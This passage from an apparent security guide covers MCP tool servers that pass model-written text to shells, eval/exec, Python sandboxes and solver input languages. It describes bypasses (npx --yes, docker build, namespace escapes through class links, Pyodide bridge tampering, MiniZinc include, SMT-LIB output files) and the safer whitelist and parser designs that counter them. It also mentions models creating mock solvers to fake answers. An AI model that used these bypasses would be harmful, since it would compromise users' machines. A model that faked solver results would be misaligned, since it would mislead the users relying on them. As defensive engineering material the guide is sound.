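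The whitelist in `mcp-shell` covered only the program's name. The server checked the arguments against a denylist of forbidden characters. NVD files the bash flaw under CWE-183, the category for whitelists that permit too much. SecureLayer7 files it under CWE-184, the category for incomplete denylists, but calls that category a "permissive list". The mismatch is probably a slip, but both categories fit the flaw.

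A separate project with a similar name, `mcp-shell-server`, shows how much work a thorough denylist takes. Its README, which appears in Claude Marketplaces' *Shell*, describes a whitelist of program names and a long list of forbidden arguments. The rules for Git follow the option grammar of version 2.53.0. For `git send-email`, the server reads the options in three passes, as Git does. It checks every `tar` call against the grammars of two versions of `tar` and refuses the call if either version would start a helper program.

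The server forbids `deno` altogether, so it rejects even `deno --version`, which only prints a version number. It also rejects some `tar` calls that would be harmless on the machine in question. Yet the README describes the rules as non-exhaustive and the server as "not a sandbox". If a later version of Git adds an option that starts a program, the server may let it through until somebody updates the rules. A whitelist with only `--oneline` and `--max-count` would refuse it without any update. Writing a denylist requires knowing everything a program can do in every version that users may have, whereas writing a whitelist only requires knowing which options users need and what those few options do.

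Combining a whitelist with a denylist doesn't help much if both are coarse. The agent zeptoclaw, which runs shell commands, had a strict mode that used both. CIRCL's *GHSA-5WP8-Q9MX-8JX8* (2026) reports that attackers could get past the whitelist with shell punctuation, the denylist's patterns with an extra option, and the denylist's exact-text entries with a wildcard in a file name.

Denylists are useful as a check on the operator, as with the startup warning in `mcp-shell` 0.6.0. `mcp-shell-server` goes further and refuses some programs even if the operator has whitelisted them. A gap in such a list does limited harm, because a program missing from it is still blocked unless the operator has whitelisted it by mistake.

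### Commands that launch MCP servers

A local MCP server is a program that the host starts from a settings entry containing a program name and a list of arguments. For `mcp-shell`, the entry names `docker` and tells it to run the project's image. Anyone who can write such an entry can start any program. This matters little on a desktop computer, where users can already start programs, but it is a serious problem if a web application lets its users fill in the entry and then starts the program on the company's machine.

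In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a report on this danger. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is by design and that developers are responsible for sanitising the command. Anthropic has a point, since a library that starts programs can't know which ones an application should permit. But this leaves each developer to design a whitelist, and those in Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building AI applications, were too coarse.

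Rapid7's *CVE-2026-56274* describes how Flowise's checks failed in versions before 3.1.2. Anyone with an account, whatever their role, could set up an MCP server. Flowise also had a denylist of flags for the launch programs. It blocked `-y` for `npx`, which downloads and runs a package, but not the equivalent `--yes`. It also didn't block `docker build`, which runs the commands in a build file. Like bash, `npx` and `docker` exist to run other code, so allowing them by name lets a user run nearly anything.

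The most precise level of whitelist also works here. An administrator can write the complete launch command for each approved server, and users can pick one by name, much as the model picks a script in `mcp-shell`. Many users will be annoyed at having to ask the administrator for each new server, but the restriction seems worthwhile on a machine that several people share.

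## Model-written text passed to eval and exec

A Vega-Lite specification describes a chart as a set of names and values, such as which column goes on which axis and whether to draw bars or lines. `mcp_vegalite_server` lets a model save a table of data and then draw it by sending a specification. The drawing tool needs only a data structure from the model, but its handler runs the model's text as Python code. Li and Gao (2025) print the handler in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* as an example of what their scanner for vulnerable servers found.

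In the copy of the server that markomitranic, in *Data Visualization MCP Server*, published, this line reads the specification:

```python
vegalite_specification = eval(arguments["vegalite_specification"])
```

Python's `eval` evaluates a string as an expression and returns the result. Given `{"mark": "bar"}`, it returns a dictionary of names and values, which is all the developer wanted. But a function call is also an expression, and `eval` runs the call to get its value, even if the call deletes a file or starts a program. This happens before the server looks up the saved table and adds its rows to the specification. If either of those steps fails, the model gets an ordinary error message, but the code has already run.

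NVD's *CVE-2026-1977 Detail*, the official record of the flaw, dates from February 2026 and rates its severity 5.3 out of 10. The maintainer had not yet responded to the report. The entry describes the attack as remote, but in markomitranic's copy the server communicates only with the host that started it, so a remote attacker would have to plant text for the model to read.

### Reading the same text as data

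The server's README, which a directory reproduces as *Vega-Lite*, describes the argument as a JSON string. Python has a parser for JSON, and the repair is one line:

```python
vegalite_specification = json.loads(arguments["vegalite_specification"])
```

A JSON parser either builds objects, lists, strings, numbers, `true`, `false` and `null` from the text or reports an error. JSON has no notation for calling a function or looking up a variable, so a function call in the text is a syntax error.

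The parser also handles valid specifications that `eval` fails on. JSON's `true` is spelled `True` in Python, so `eval` treats `true` as an undefined variable. A correct specification that uses `"point": true` to show the points on a line therefore fails in the published server. After the repair, a model that has learned to write `True` will get an error, but it can correct itself.

Better still, the schema could declare the specification as an object, so the handler would have no string to parse or evaluate. The same server's `save_data` tool already declares its rows as an array of objects, and the MCP library parses them with the rest of the call's JSON before the handler receives them.

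The parser's guarantee covers only reading the text. A Vega-Lite specification can contain small formulas and web addresses, which the drawing library interprets later. The author still has to check what that library does with them, as with a solver's input file.

### A script runner named `safe_eval`

The MCP Data Science Server, by the developer reading-plus-ai, has a tool called `run_script` that lets a model explore tables of data by writing Python. Its code, which the server directory Glama reproduces, passes the model's script to `exec`. While `eval` works out one expression, `exec` runs a whole program, including loops and imports. Reformatted, the call looks like this:

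```python
exec(script,
     {'pd': pd, 'np': np, 'scipy': scipy,
      'sklearn': sklearn, 'statsmodels': sm},
     local_dict)
```

The dictionary after `script` supplies the script's global names. The developer listed five libraries for statistics and data analysis in it and put the call in a function named `safe_eval`, but the list doesn't work as a whitelist. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-63603* (2025) explains that Python adds an entry called `__builtins__` to any such dictionary that lacks one. That entry holds the functions available everywhere in Python, including those for opening files and importing modules, so a script could import any module. Python's default is the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, since leaving an entry out grants more access.

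The tool's description does forbid two things, overwriting the original tables and drawing charts. Nothing in the handler enforces either rule.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw. INCIBE describes the result as complete system compromise but gives it a score of only 6.5. The catalogue entry for the server, reading-plus-ai's *Data Exploration*, had warned months earlier that it "Will execute arbitrary Python code on your machine". By Sun and colleagues' standard, `run_script` works as intended. The name `safe_eval` is harder to defend, because a developer who reads or copies the code may believe the function is safe.

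Adding an empty `__builtins__` entry to the dictionary, an easy repair that INCIBE's explanation suggests, would have stopped Python from supplying the full one, but it would not have made the function safe.

### Why removing names does not confine Python

In *Eval really is dangerous*, a 2012 blog post, Batchelder goes through the usual attempts to make Python's `eval` safe by restricting it. One is to run the code with an empty namespace (the table where Python looks up names). The code then can't use the `os` module, which controls files and processes, just by naming it, but it can still load `os` with the built-in import function. The next attempt removes the built-in functions as well. Real Python, a programming course site, shows that code that worked before now stops with an error because the function it names is gone.

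Emptying the namespace doesn't keep code away from the built-in functions, because code can reach an object without looking up its name. Every value in Python, even an empty string, has a link to its class, which defines what kind of value it is. Each class links to the more general classes it builds on, up to a single class from which all others descend. That class can list its descendants, which include classes from modules the server has loaded for its own use. The functions in those classes keep a link to the namespace of the module where they were defined, which still contains the built-in functions. An attacker who follows these links gets back everything the developer removed.

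In `safe_eval` the detour isn't necessary, because the listed libraries include pandas, which can read and write files. Each library also keeps references to the modules it uses, so code that can use pandas can also reach modules that aren't on the list.

Blocking the links one by one would be another denylist, and Python has many features that run code in unexpected places. For example, the guide Python Security points out that a string which refers to a character by its Unicode name makes Python import a module. The guide recommends putting CPython, the standard Python interpreter, inside a sandbox rather than building a sandbox inside CPython.

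Python's maintainers have said for years that restricting `eval` does not make it secure. When a user reported in 2020 that code could get around a restricted `eval`, Heimes (2020), in *security hole in eval()*, replied that the function was never guaranteed to block access to the built-in functions. In the same discussion, Stinner (2020) added that anyone who can run Python code gets full access to the machine, and recommended a container or another sandbox. The official documentation was less clear until March 2026, when StanFromIreland (2026), in *Warn that overriding \_\_builtins\_\_ for eval is not a security mechanism*, proposed an explicit warning because the existing text misled users. The maintainers accepted it the next day.

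#### The modules Python withdrew

Python once had a restricted mode, with two modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, meant to run untrusted code safely. According to the old manual, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Turning String into Numerical Equation*, the interpreter treated code as restricted if its `__builtins__` entry was not the standard one. Python then refused certain operations, such as opening a file.

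Python 2.3 disabled both modules in 2003 because of security holes that the developers could not readily fix, and Python 3 removed them. Part of the mechanism stayed in Python 2 for some years without much explanation. Steven Bethard, quoted in Bajo (2005), guessed that nobody wanted to advertise these features because nobody could guarantee that they were secure. In today's Python, replacing `__builtins__` only removes names and no longer switches on any restrictions.

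#### Python inside a JavaScript program

Running the code in a different interpreter doesn't help if that interpreter can reach back into the server, so the boundary has to enclose everything the interpreter can reach. The server `mcp-run-python` ran its scripts in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program, and left open the bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects. GitLab reports that a script could use this bridge to change the running server, for instance by replacing a harmless file-reading tool with one that also sends the files to an attacker. Later calls would go to the altered tool, and the user would see nothing unusual.

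### Replacements, from the weakest to the strongest

Most tools that call `eval` need only a small part of what it can do. Several replacements exist, and the best is the least powerful one that does the job.

#### A data parser

A parser is enough when the model supplies only values and the server's own code performs every operation. JSON suits structures such as the chart specification. For a single number, Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, part of a guide to secure programming, recommends Python's `int` and `float`. These would also have made `eval` unnecessary in the toy solver tool, whose developer used it so that the model could write "2 * 250" for the number of iterations. `int` rejects that text, but the model can send 500 instead.

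Python also has `ast.literal_eval`, which reads values in Python notation without running code. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, recommends it for text from untrusted sources in its rule *eval-used / W0123*. Python's documentation now advises against that use, because a fairly short input can exhaust the memory or crash the interpreter. The bug report *Ideas for making ast.literal_eval() usable* suggests refusing input longer than 300 characters, but says this makes the function useless for larger data. The limit would exclude many chart specifications. `literal_eval` also has the same problem with `true` as `eval`, so following Pylint's advice in the chart server would prevent code execution without fixing that bug.

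#### A table from words to functions

If the model has to choose an operation, the handler can keep a table, often called a dispatch table, that connects each permitted word to a function:

```python
STATISTICS = {"mean": np.mean, "median": np.median, "max": np.max}

def summarise(table, column, statistic):
    return float(STATISTICS[statistic](TABLES[table][column]))
```

The model can write "median" and get the median, but any word that isn't in the table causes an error. The schema can list the same words under `enum` to give the model its choices. A data-science server with a table of twenty functions like this could answer many common questions about a data set without running a script.

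The table is safe because somebody chose its entries. Replacing it with `getattr(np, statistic)` would avoid having to maintain it, but that expression looks up any NumPy function by name, so it would accept "median" and also functions that read and write files.

#### A small formula language

A table can't cover a formula that the user makes up. Suppose an engineer wants to colour a flow simulation by dynamic pressure, the pressure due to the air's motion, and the model sends the formula `0.5*rho*v**2`, where `rho` is the density of the air, `v` is its speed, and `**` means "to the power of".

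The handler can use Python's own parser to read the formula without running it. The parser produces a syntax tree, in which each node represents one construct:

```
BinOp  Mult
├─ BinOp  Mult
│  ├─ Constant  0.5
│  └─ Name  rho
└─ BinOp  Pow
   ├─ Name  v
   └─ Constant  2
```

A `BinOp` node is an operation on two values, such as a multiplication (`Mult`) or a power (`Pow`). The handler then works through the tree and calculates the result itself:

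```python
import ast, math, operator

def power(base, exponent):
    if abs(exponent) > 10:
        raise ValueError("exponents must lie between -10 and 10")
    return math.pow(base, exponent)

OPERATORS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
             ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv,
             ast.Pow: power}

def value_of(node, values):
    if type(node) is ast.Constant and type(node.value) in (int, float):
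        return float(node.value)
    if type(node) is ast.Name and node.id in values:
        return float(values[node.id])
    if type(node) is ast.BinOp and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](value_of(node.left, values),

value_of(node.right, values))
    raise ValueError(f"not permitted: {ast.unparse(node)}")

def calculate(formula, values):
    if len(formula) > 200:
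        raise ValueError("formula is longer than 200 characters")
    result = value_of(ast.parse(formula, mode="eval").body, values)
    if not math.isfinite(result):
        raise ValueError("the result is not a finite number")
    return result
```

With a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 30 metres per second, `calculate` returns 540 pascals. The code permits numbers, the variables in `values` and five operations. Anything else reaches the last line of `value_of`, which raises an error. That includes function calls, which are `Call` nodes, and attribute access, which is an `Attribute` node. An expression therefore can't use them to escape an empty namespace, even if the programmer doesn't know that such an escape exists.

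The list also omits `UnaryOp`, the node type Python uses for the minus sign in `v**-2`, so the code rejects the formula even though an exponent of -2 is within the limits. Adding two lines would allow it.

A formula made only of permitted parts can still exhaust the machine's memory, because Python's whole numbers can grow until they fill it. The seven-character formula `9**9**9` produces a number with about 370 million digits. The limit in `power` blocks that exponent, but it would not be enough with whole numbers, because a formula can raise the result of one power to another. Raising a number to the tenth power nine times in a row keeps each exponent within the limit, yet amounts to an exponent of a billion and fits easily into 200 characters. The handler therefore converts every number to a `float`, which always takes up 64 bits. If a result is too large for that format, the calculation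 ends with an error instead of filling up memory.

The check on `node.value` matters for a similar reason. Older versions of Python had a node called `Num` for numbers only. Its replacement, `Constant`, can also hold text and other fixed values, as the Python documentation's *ast* page explains. A developer who updates an old checker by simply replacing `Num` with `Constant` lets strings in, and multiplying a short string by a large number also fills the memory. The same page warns that the syntax tree might change with each Python release. The whitelist rejects any new kind of node, but developers need to review a permitted node again if its meaning expands.

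A developer can also write a parser for a custom language, as Real Python suggests for a calculator. This takes more work than using Python's parser, but the language then includes only the features the developer adds.

#### A syntax-tree check before running the code

If the tool needs loops, intermediate variables or library calls, evaluating each node in the handler's own code becomes impractical. The handler can instead check that the whole syntax tree contains only permitted node types, then let Python run the code. This is the most powerful replacement but also the riskiest, because Python still runs text from the model, and a mistake in the check can give the model full access to the language.

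An example from Real Python inspects the compiled expression and rejects it if it uses any names. It accepts `3 + 4 * 5 + 25 / 2` and rejects a call to `sum`. But it checks only the outermost piece of compiled code, and Python stores the names used inside a nested function separately, so an expression that defines a small function within itself can pass the check. Checking the whole syntax tree would find the nested function. The example also has no limit on exponents. Real Python recommends treating it as a guardrail, which is about right.

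Checking the syntax tree works well for arithmetic but much less well for scripts that use libraries. Nearly every line of a pandas script uses an attribute or method, such as `table.mean()`, so the check must permit `Attribute` and `Call` nodes and then separate the harmless ones from calls like `table.to_csv()`, which has the same form but writes a file. Some functions also interpret text inside a string. Python's `str.format` can read an object's attributes, and the pandas `query` function takes a condition written as text. This text appears in the tree as a single constant, so checking node types doesn't reveal what it does. To catch these cases, the tool's author has to whitelist each library function and check its arguments.

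An Ansys server for simulators puts a check of this kind in front of its run-code tool, and some constraint solvers accept constraint models written as Python programs. For tools like these, the check helps catch a language model's mistakes early, but the server still falls under the third design rule and needs a sandbox around the process that runs the code.

### Evaluation hidden inside libraries

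A developer who avoids `eval` may still call it through a library. SymPy, a Python algebra library, is an obvious choice for the dynamic-pressure formula because its `sympify` function turns the text `0.5*rho*v**2` into a formula that a program can simplify or differentiate. `sympify` does this by rewriting the text slightly and passing it to `eval`. SymPy's documentation warns against using `sympify` on unsanitised input, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the names that `sympify` and the related `parse_expr` call `eval`. A handler that needs SymPy can first check the formula's syntax tree, much as `calculate` does, and then build the SymPy formula from the permitted nodes.

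Loading some file formats can also run code. OpenStack's *Avoid dangerous file parsing and object serialization libraries* points out that YAML, a common format for settings, can contain embedded Python code. PyYAML, the usual library for reading YAML, has a safe way to load a file, but developers have to choose it. Pickle, Python's format for storing objects, has no safe way to load one. A tool that loads a saved table from a path the model supplies may therefore run code that somebody hid in it. JavaScript's `Function` constructor turns a string into a working function, much as `eval` would.

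The MCP Security Standard rule's search for text such as `exec(` and `eval(` misses all of these. It would flag `ast.literal_eval(` even though that function doesn't run code, and it would miss `sympify(`, which does. A reviewer can instead trace each string the model supplies to every function that receives it and check what that function does with text.

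## Constraint solvers with their own model languages or general Python

A tool that runs a solver on one of twelve prepared cases needs no free text from the language model. If the tool has to solve new problems, someone must write each one down, and in a chat that is usually the language model. The server's author can still choose which language the model writes in. Some constraint solvers read a language made only for describing problems, and others are Python libraries.

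MCP Solver, a server by Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, came out in December 2024 with support for MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems. In 2025 Szeider added modes in which the model writes Python, and the current version accepts only Python.

### Building a problem one item at a time

Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* describes version 3.3.0, which has six tools. The language model builds a description of the problem from items, each a complete statement such as a variable or a constraint. `add_item`, `replace_item` and `delete_item` edit the description at a numbered position. `clear_model` empties the description, `get_model` displays it, and `solve_model` runs the solver. Constraint programmers call the finished description a model or an encoding, and "encoding" avoids confusion with the language model.

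Suppose a user has ten hours of machine time for two jobs, and the first job needs four hours more than the second. In MiniZinc the encoding could look like this, with the position of each item on the left:

```
0   var 0..10: x;
1   var 0..10: y;
2   constraint x + y = 10;
3   constraint x - y = 4;
4   solve satisfy;
```

The solver returns 7 and 3. After each edit, the server combines all the items and sends them to MiniZinc's own analyser, which checks syntax, types and consistency. If the model had written `z` instead of `y` in item 2, the analyser would have reported an undefined name, with its line and column. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025), an earlier preprint about the same server, adds that the server keeps an edit only if the check succeeds. The model can then correct the one faulty item instead of searching a long encoding for the mistake.

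This check finds mistakes in the encoding. It isn't a security check, since an item with correct syntax and types passes whatever its purpose.

The model also chooses the time limit, through the timeout argument of `solve_model`. A maximum of 30 seconds was enough in Szeider's tests. The handler should enforce its own maximum, as with the number of iterations in the toy solver tool, because the whole server waits while the solver runs. A time limit doesn't limit memory, and a badly posed problem can fill a machine's memory in well under 30 seconds. Neither paper mentions a memory limit.

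### The same problem in Python

MCP Solver's Z3 mode uses Z3, a solver that handles whole numbers, fractions, arrays and other types of data. There the model would write something like this:

```python
from z3 import *
from mcp_solver.z3 import export_solution

x, y = Int("x"), Int("y")
solver = Solver()
solver.add(x + y == 10, x - y == 4)
if solver.check() == sat:
    export_solution(solver=solver, variables={"x": x, "y": y})
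```

The answer is again 7 and 3, but this text is a Python program. The mode's instructions in Glama's *MCP Solver* encourage the model to use loops and functions, and one of their examples adds up cubes in ordinary Python before calling Z3. Two more modes also take Python and use PySAT, a library for problems whose variables can each be only true or false. One mode looks for values that satisfy every condition, and the other, MaxSAT, looks for the best compromise when that is impossible.

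The six tools are the same in every mode, so the list of tools gives no hint of the difference. Szeider's conference paper describes these arrangements:

| Mode | The model writes | Check before solving | Where the text runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniZinc | MiniZinc | MiniZinc's analyser | solver processes that the MiniZinc library manages |
| PySAT and MaxSAT | Python | syntax, permitted imports, common coding mistakes | a separate process |
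| Z3 | Python | syntax, banned operations such as file access and dynamic evaluation | the server's main process |

The last entry conflicts with the preprint, in which all Python code, including in Z3 mode, runs in separate processes. The conference paper is also inconsistent, because in its workflow overview the server solves every problem in an isolated process. The preprint describes an earlier version, in which MaxSAT was still planned, so the design may have changed since. An operator who wants to use Z3 mode would have to check the installed version's code.

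If the table is right about Z3 mode, it has the weakest protection of the four. Szeider describes a restricted namespace that exposes only approved operations and Z3's functions. Python's maintainers do not consider such a namespace a security boundary, for the same reasons that apply to `safe_eval`, and a script that escapes it is already inside the server. The time limit is also weaker. If it uses an ordinary Python alarm, Python handles the alarm only after the current library call returns, and a single call to Z3 can last for hours.

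The PySAT modes have a different gap. Their import policy allows only listed modules, but PySAT has to be on the list, and its formula objects have a method that writes the formula to any path the caller gives. A script can therefore write files using only permitted imports, unless the check also covers the methods of permitted libraries.

According to the preprint, the server removes access to the file system and the network. Apart from the separate process, the only means the preprint describes is a reduced set of built-in functions and standard modules. It mentions no limit that the operating system enforces, so "removed" probably means that the usual function and module names are missing.

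### What a separate process protects

The operating system gives each process its own memory. If a solver crashes in a separate process, the server carries on. A script also can't easily replace one of the server's tools, as scripts in `mcp-run-python` could, and the server can kill the process when its time is up. These are good reasons to use one. (On some Linux systems even the memory is less separate than it looks, because a process may attach to another process of the same user as a debugger.)

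Running a PySAT script in its own process does not by itself restrict its access to files or the network. A new process normally runs under the same user account as the process that started it, and the operating system uses the account to determine which files it may open. The script can therefore read the user's keys and documents, change them, and send them to another computer, just as the server could. The PySAT modes' limit on processor time hardly restricts this, since a script waiting for a network reply uses almost no processor time.

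The QWED-MCP server has a tool that runs Python with Z3 and SymPy. According to the tool's description, Glama's *execute_python_code*, the code runs in a subprocess with restricted environment variables but with the server's privileges, and users should make sure that inputs are trusted. That is hard to do when a language model writes the inputs. Restricting the variables keeps a script from finding passwords stored in them, but not passwords stored in files. Limits on files and connections have to come from the operating system.

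### Declarative languages with features for reading, writing and running

MiniZinc is a declarative language, whose text states the conditions an answer must meet and not the steps for finding one. It has no statement for deleting a file or opening a network connection, so treating the five lines above as harmless data is roughly right. But to support large projects, designers of these languages have added features that access things outside the problem.

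#### File inclusion in MiniZinc

An `include` item in MiniZinc loads another file by name, usually to bring in constraints from the standard library, such as the rule that a group of variables must all have different values. The name can also be a path to any other file on the machine, which MiniZinc will try to parse if the account can read it. A password file isn't valid MiniZinc, so parsing fails with a syntax error, and MiniZinc's command-line program prints the line it couldn't parse. A server that forwards the error message puts that line in the language model's context. If the file contains valid MiniZinc data, the encoding can use the values and print them.

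MCP Solver reports the line and column of an error, but Szeider doesn't specify whether it also returns any text from the file. The server could easily close this hole by refusing `include` altogether. Few users would notice, because it automatically adds the necessary global definitions to each encoding.

The choice of solver can be a risk as well as the text of the encoding. Another server in Glama's directory has a single tool, `solve_constraint`, which accepts any MiniZinc model and a choice of solver, and the developer also runs a public copy. MiniZinc's solver option accepts either a short name or the path of a configuration file, which can name the program to start. A handler that passes the language model's solver argument through unchecked would let it select a program to run if a suitable configuration file is on the disk. Restricting the argument to an `enum` of the installed solvers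 avoids this.

#### Scripts in answer set programming

Answer set programming describes a problem as facts and logical rules, and the solver looks for sets of facts that fit the rules. TU Wien's *Neurosymbolic AI* lists clingo, a widely used answer set solver, among the backends for MCP Solver. A clingo program can contain Python code in a `#script` block. Programmers use these blocks to control the search or to do calculations that are awkward to express as rules.

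Whether the block runs depends on how the server starts the solver. The `clingo` command-line program runs embedded Python if its build includes Python support. Clingo's Python library leaves the feature off until the calling program turns it on. Two servers could therefore accept the same text and only one would let the model run code, so a reviewer can't tell whether this is possible just from knowing that the input is a logic program. Developers whose servers use the command-line program can install a build without Python or Lua, the other scripting language clingo supports, which is safer than searching the text for `#script`.

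#### Output files in SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB is the common text format for solvers such as Z3. An SMT-LIB file is a sequence of commands in brackets, most of which declare a variable, state a condition or ask for a result. The `:regular-output-channel` option sends the solver's output to a named file instead of the screen, and the `echo` command prints whatever text follows it. A problem description can use both to write chosen text to a chosen file, which can do damage if another program later runs the file's contents as commands.

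One Z3 server in Glama's directory has a tool that runs Python code and another, `solve_smtlib`, that takes SMT-LIB text. A careful operator might turn off the Python tool and keep `solve_smtlib`. Whether that is enough depends on how the handler passes the text to Z3. If the handler saves the text to a file and runs Z3 on that file, the output option would still work.

A whitelist for SMT-LIB is quick to write because every command begins with its own name. Declarations, assertions, `check-sat`, `get-model` and a few others cover ordinary problems, and the handler can parse the brackets and refuse the rest. MiniZinc's `include` and clingo's `#script` are just as easy to recognise with a parser. A list like this wouldn't work for Python, and that difference probably matters more than whether a language is declarative.

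### Problems as structured data

A server can also take the parts of the problem as separate fields instead of as text in a problem language. In USolver, whose schema appears in Glama's *solve_z3*, the model sends a list of variables, each with a name and one of four types (integer, real, boolean or string). Each constraint, however, has an `expression` field that accepts any string, and the schema doesn't specify how the handler turns `x + y == 10` into a Z3 constraint. The shortest way to do this in Python is `eval`, which would undo the benefit of the typed variables. A handler can keep that benefit by reading the syntax tree itself, as in the dynamic-pressure example.

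IBM's server for OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library, narrows the constraints too. Glama's *CHUK MCP Solver* lists the kinds it supports, including linear constraints, `all_different`, and rules that keep jobs from overlapping on one machine. With a fixed list of kinds, a constraint can be plain data. The first condition of the machine-time problem might look like this (the format is only an illustration):

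```json
{ "kind": "linear", "coefficients": {"x": 1, "y": 1}, "equals": 10 }
```

The handler calls the matching library function and has no formula to interpret, but a problem has to fit the list. If a user's condition multiplies two variables and the list has only linear constraints, the language model must express the condition another way or leave the problem unsolved.

### General Python in a persistent session

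Szeider's later paper, *CP-Agent* (2025), instead describes an agent that solves constraint problems by writing and running ordinary Python, with almost no special-purpose tools. It uses CPMpy, a Python library that can pass the same problem to several solvers. The code runs in an IPython kernel, a process that keeps variables, functions and imports between code executions, so the agent can load the data once, try a constraint, look at the result and change only that constraint.

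Other hosts can use the same kernel through an MCP server called `ipython_mcp`, which has four tools. `python_exec` runs code, `python_status` reports on the session, `python_interrupt` stops a long calculation, and `python_reset` clears the session and installs packages.

This setup runs arbitrary code by design. The kernel is a separate process but can still reach the user's files, and Szeider mentions that the agent could save its solution through `python_exec` without the dedicated tool for saving. `python_reset` also deserves attention, because a Python package can run its own code when imported. In a persistent session, unlike in one-off scripts, hostile code that runs once can replace a function that later, legitimate code relies on, and the user may get wrong answers until somebody resets the kernel.

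#### The benchmark

Szeider tested CP-Agent on CP-Bench, a set of 101 constraint problems described in plain English. Of these, 71 require any valid answer and 30 require the best one. Before the test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions, added a precise output format to every problem, and corrected 19 of the reference solutions, some of which rejected valid answers.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in each of three runs. Szeider also tried six language models on ten of the problems, three times each:

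| Language model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83% |
| Grok-code-fast-1 | 80% |

Most failures of the three weakest models were on one problem, a basketball schedule with nine kinds of constraints.

#### The move to version 4

According to the README in Glama's *MCP Solver*, version 4 of MCP Solver removed the editing tools, and the model now writes complete Python programs in a persistent kernel. MiniZinc mode is gone too, although version 3 remains available on a separate branch. The model sends its finished program to `submit_code`, which checks the syntax and stores it. This check can't protect the machine, because the kernel has already run the code.

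The README describes no sandbox around the kernel. An operator who switches from MiniZinc mode to get better backends therefore moves from a language with one obvious security hole to unrestricted Python, and needs the protection that the third design rule requires.

### The argument for general execution

Szeider's main reason for using general Python is flexibility, since the agent can test an encoding on a smaller version of the problem or write its own check of the answer. In one puzzle, the agent had to match letters to digits so that a sum of 20-digit numbers came out right. It first treated each number as a single variable, which was too large for the solver. After the error message, it encoded the addition column by column, with carries, which worked. A MiniZinc server with good error messages could have prompted the same change, but it couldn't have run a separate checking program.

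Language models also do better with Python. Szeider reports that Michailidis and colleagues, who created CP-Bench, found that direct prompting reached about 65% accuracy with Python libraries and about 50% with MiniZinc. Szeider suggests that the billions of lines of Python in the training data explain the gap. MCP Solver needed longer instructions for Python, though. Each Python mode took 3,000 to 4,000 words, partly to explain how a script should export its results, while MiniZinc took fewer than 1,000. CP-Agent works with a prompt of under 50 lines, so the long instructions probably had more to do with MCP Solver's conventions than with Python.

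A general tool can also replace many special ones. Szeider found that MCP Solver worked better without several of its early tools, and adapting CP-Agent to logic programming took only a new prompt. But a server can have few tools without making them powerful. For example, `solve_constraint` is a single tool that accepts only MiniZinc.

### The argument for narrow actions

A narrow language is easier to secure because its few dangerous features can go on a list. It also makes the answer easier to trust. In MiniZinc mode, the server takes the result from the solver's library, but in the Python modes it takes whatever the script exports, which can be an answer that no solver produced. The PySAT instructions on Glama include a warning to the model, in capital letters, not to create mock solvers, which suggests that some models had done so.

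A script written in good faith can go wrong in the same way. Z3 can report that a solution exists, that none exists, or that the result is unknown because it couldn't decide. To prove a property, a script uses Z3 to search for a counterexample. The first sample in the Z3 instructions reports a failure if Z3 finds one and prints "Property verified successfully" in every other case, including unknown. A model that copies this sample will sometimes report a property as proved when Z3 couldn't decide. The author of a narrow tool can handle the unknown result once, in the server's code, for every problem.

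### What the scores show about the cost

The published results are inconclusive about whether narrow tools solve far fewer problems than general Python. If they did, many users would reasonably accept the risk of general Python.

Szeider tested MCP Solver with Claude Sonnet 4 on twenty problems, five for each mode, and ran each problem five times. All 100 runs gave correct results, including the 25 in MiniZinc mode, so having to write MiniZinc didn't stop the model from solving these problems. However, Szeider chose the problems, and only five were for MiniZinc. CP-Agent also scored 100%, on different problems and with a newer language model. Two perfect scores can't show which approach is better, and Szeider doesn't report a direct comparison.

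The gap between 65% and 50% on the original CP-Bench is the best evidence of lost accuracy, but it comes from direct prompting, without the repeated error correction that both of Szeider's systems use. The best method in that study, which combined repeated attempts with self-checking, reached only about 70%. Szeider warns against comparing these figures with CP-Agent's, because the older methods might also have done better on the clarified problems.

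The two systems differ more clearly in how much text the language model had to process. Two classic problems appear in both of Szeider's test sets, though the details may differ. For the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, MCP Solver used about 144,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 24 tool calls on average. CP-Agent used about 26,000 tokens and ran code three or four times. For the zebra puzzle, a logic riddle about neighbours, MCP Solver used about 87,000 tokens and CP-Agent about 42,000. CP-Agent's newer model and shorter prompt may explain part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from MCP Solver's adding items one by one, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model after every call. A tool that accepts a complete MiniZinc encoding would avoid most of those calls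 without giving the model any more power.

Version 4's README reports correct solutions with Claude Opus to all 229 problems in CP-Bench and a set of 128 logic-programming problems combined. This is the developer's own figure, and the README gives no score for version 3 on the same problems.

A fair test would give the same language model the 101 clarified problems twice, once with a tool that takes a whole MiniZinc encoding and once with `python_exec`, and allow the same number of attempts each time. Weaker models would be most informative because they fail often enough for a difference to show.

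## Flow simulators whose input files can run code

A model that writes a flow simulator's input file may be able to run any command, even if the tool server starts the simulator with an argument vector and no shell. The constraint languages had one or two features that reach outside the problem being solved, but OpenFOAM, a widely used free flow simulator, can compile and run C++ code contained in its input files.

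OpenFOAM has two main editions, and both can run code from input files. The OpenFOAM Foundation gives its releases version numbers such as v14, while the company OpenCFD names its releases by year and month, so v2506 dates from June 2025.

### Code in a case file

An OpenFOAM case is a folder of text files called dictionaries. Each dictionary is a series of entries made up of a keyword, a value and a semicolon. One file describes the mesh, the small cells that the simulator divides the space into. Another, `controlDict`, sets how long the simulation runs and how often it saves results.

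A value can be a calculation:

```
endTime        5000;
writeInterval  #calc "$endTime / 5";
```

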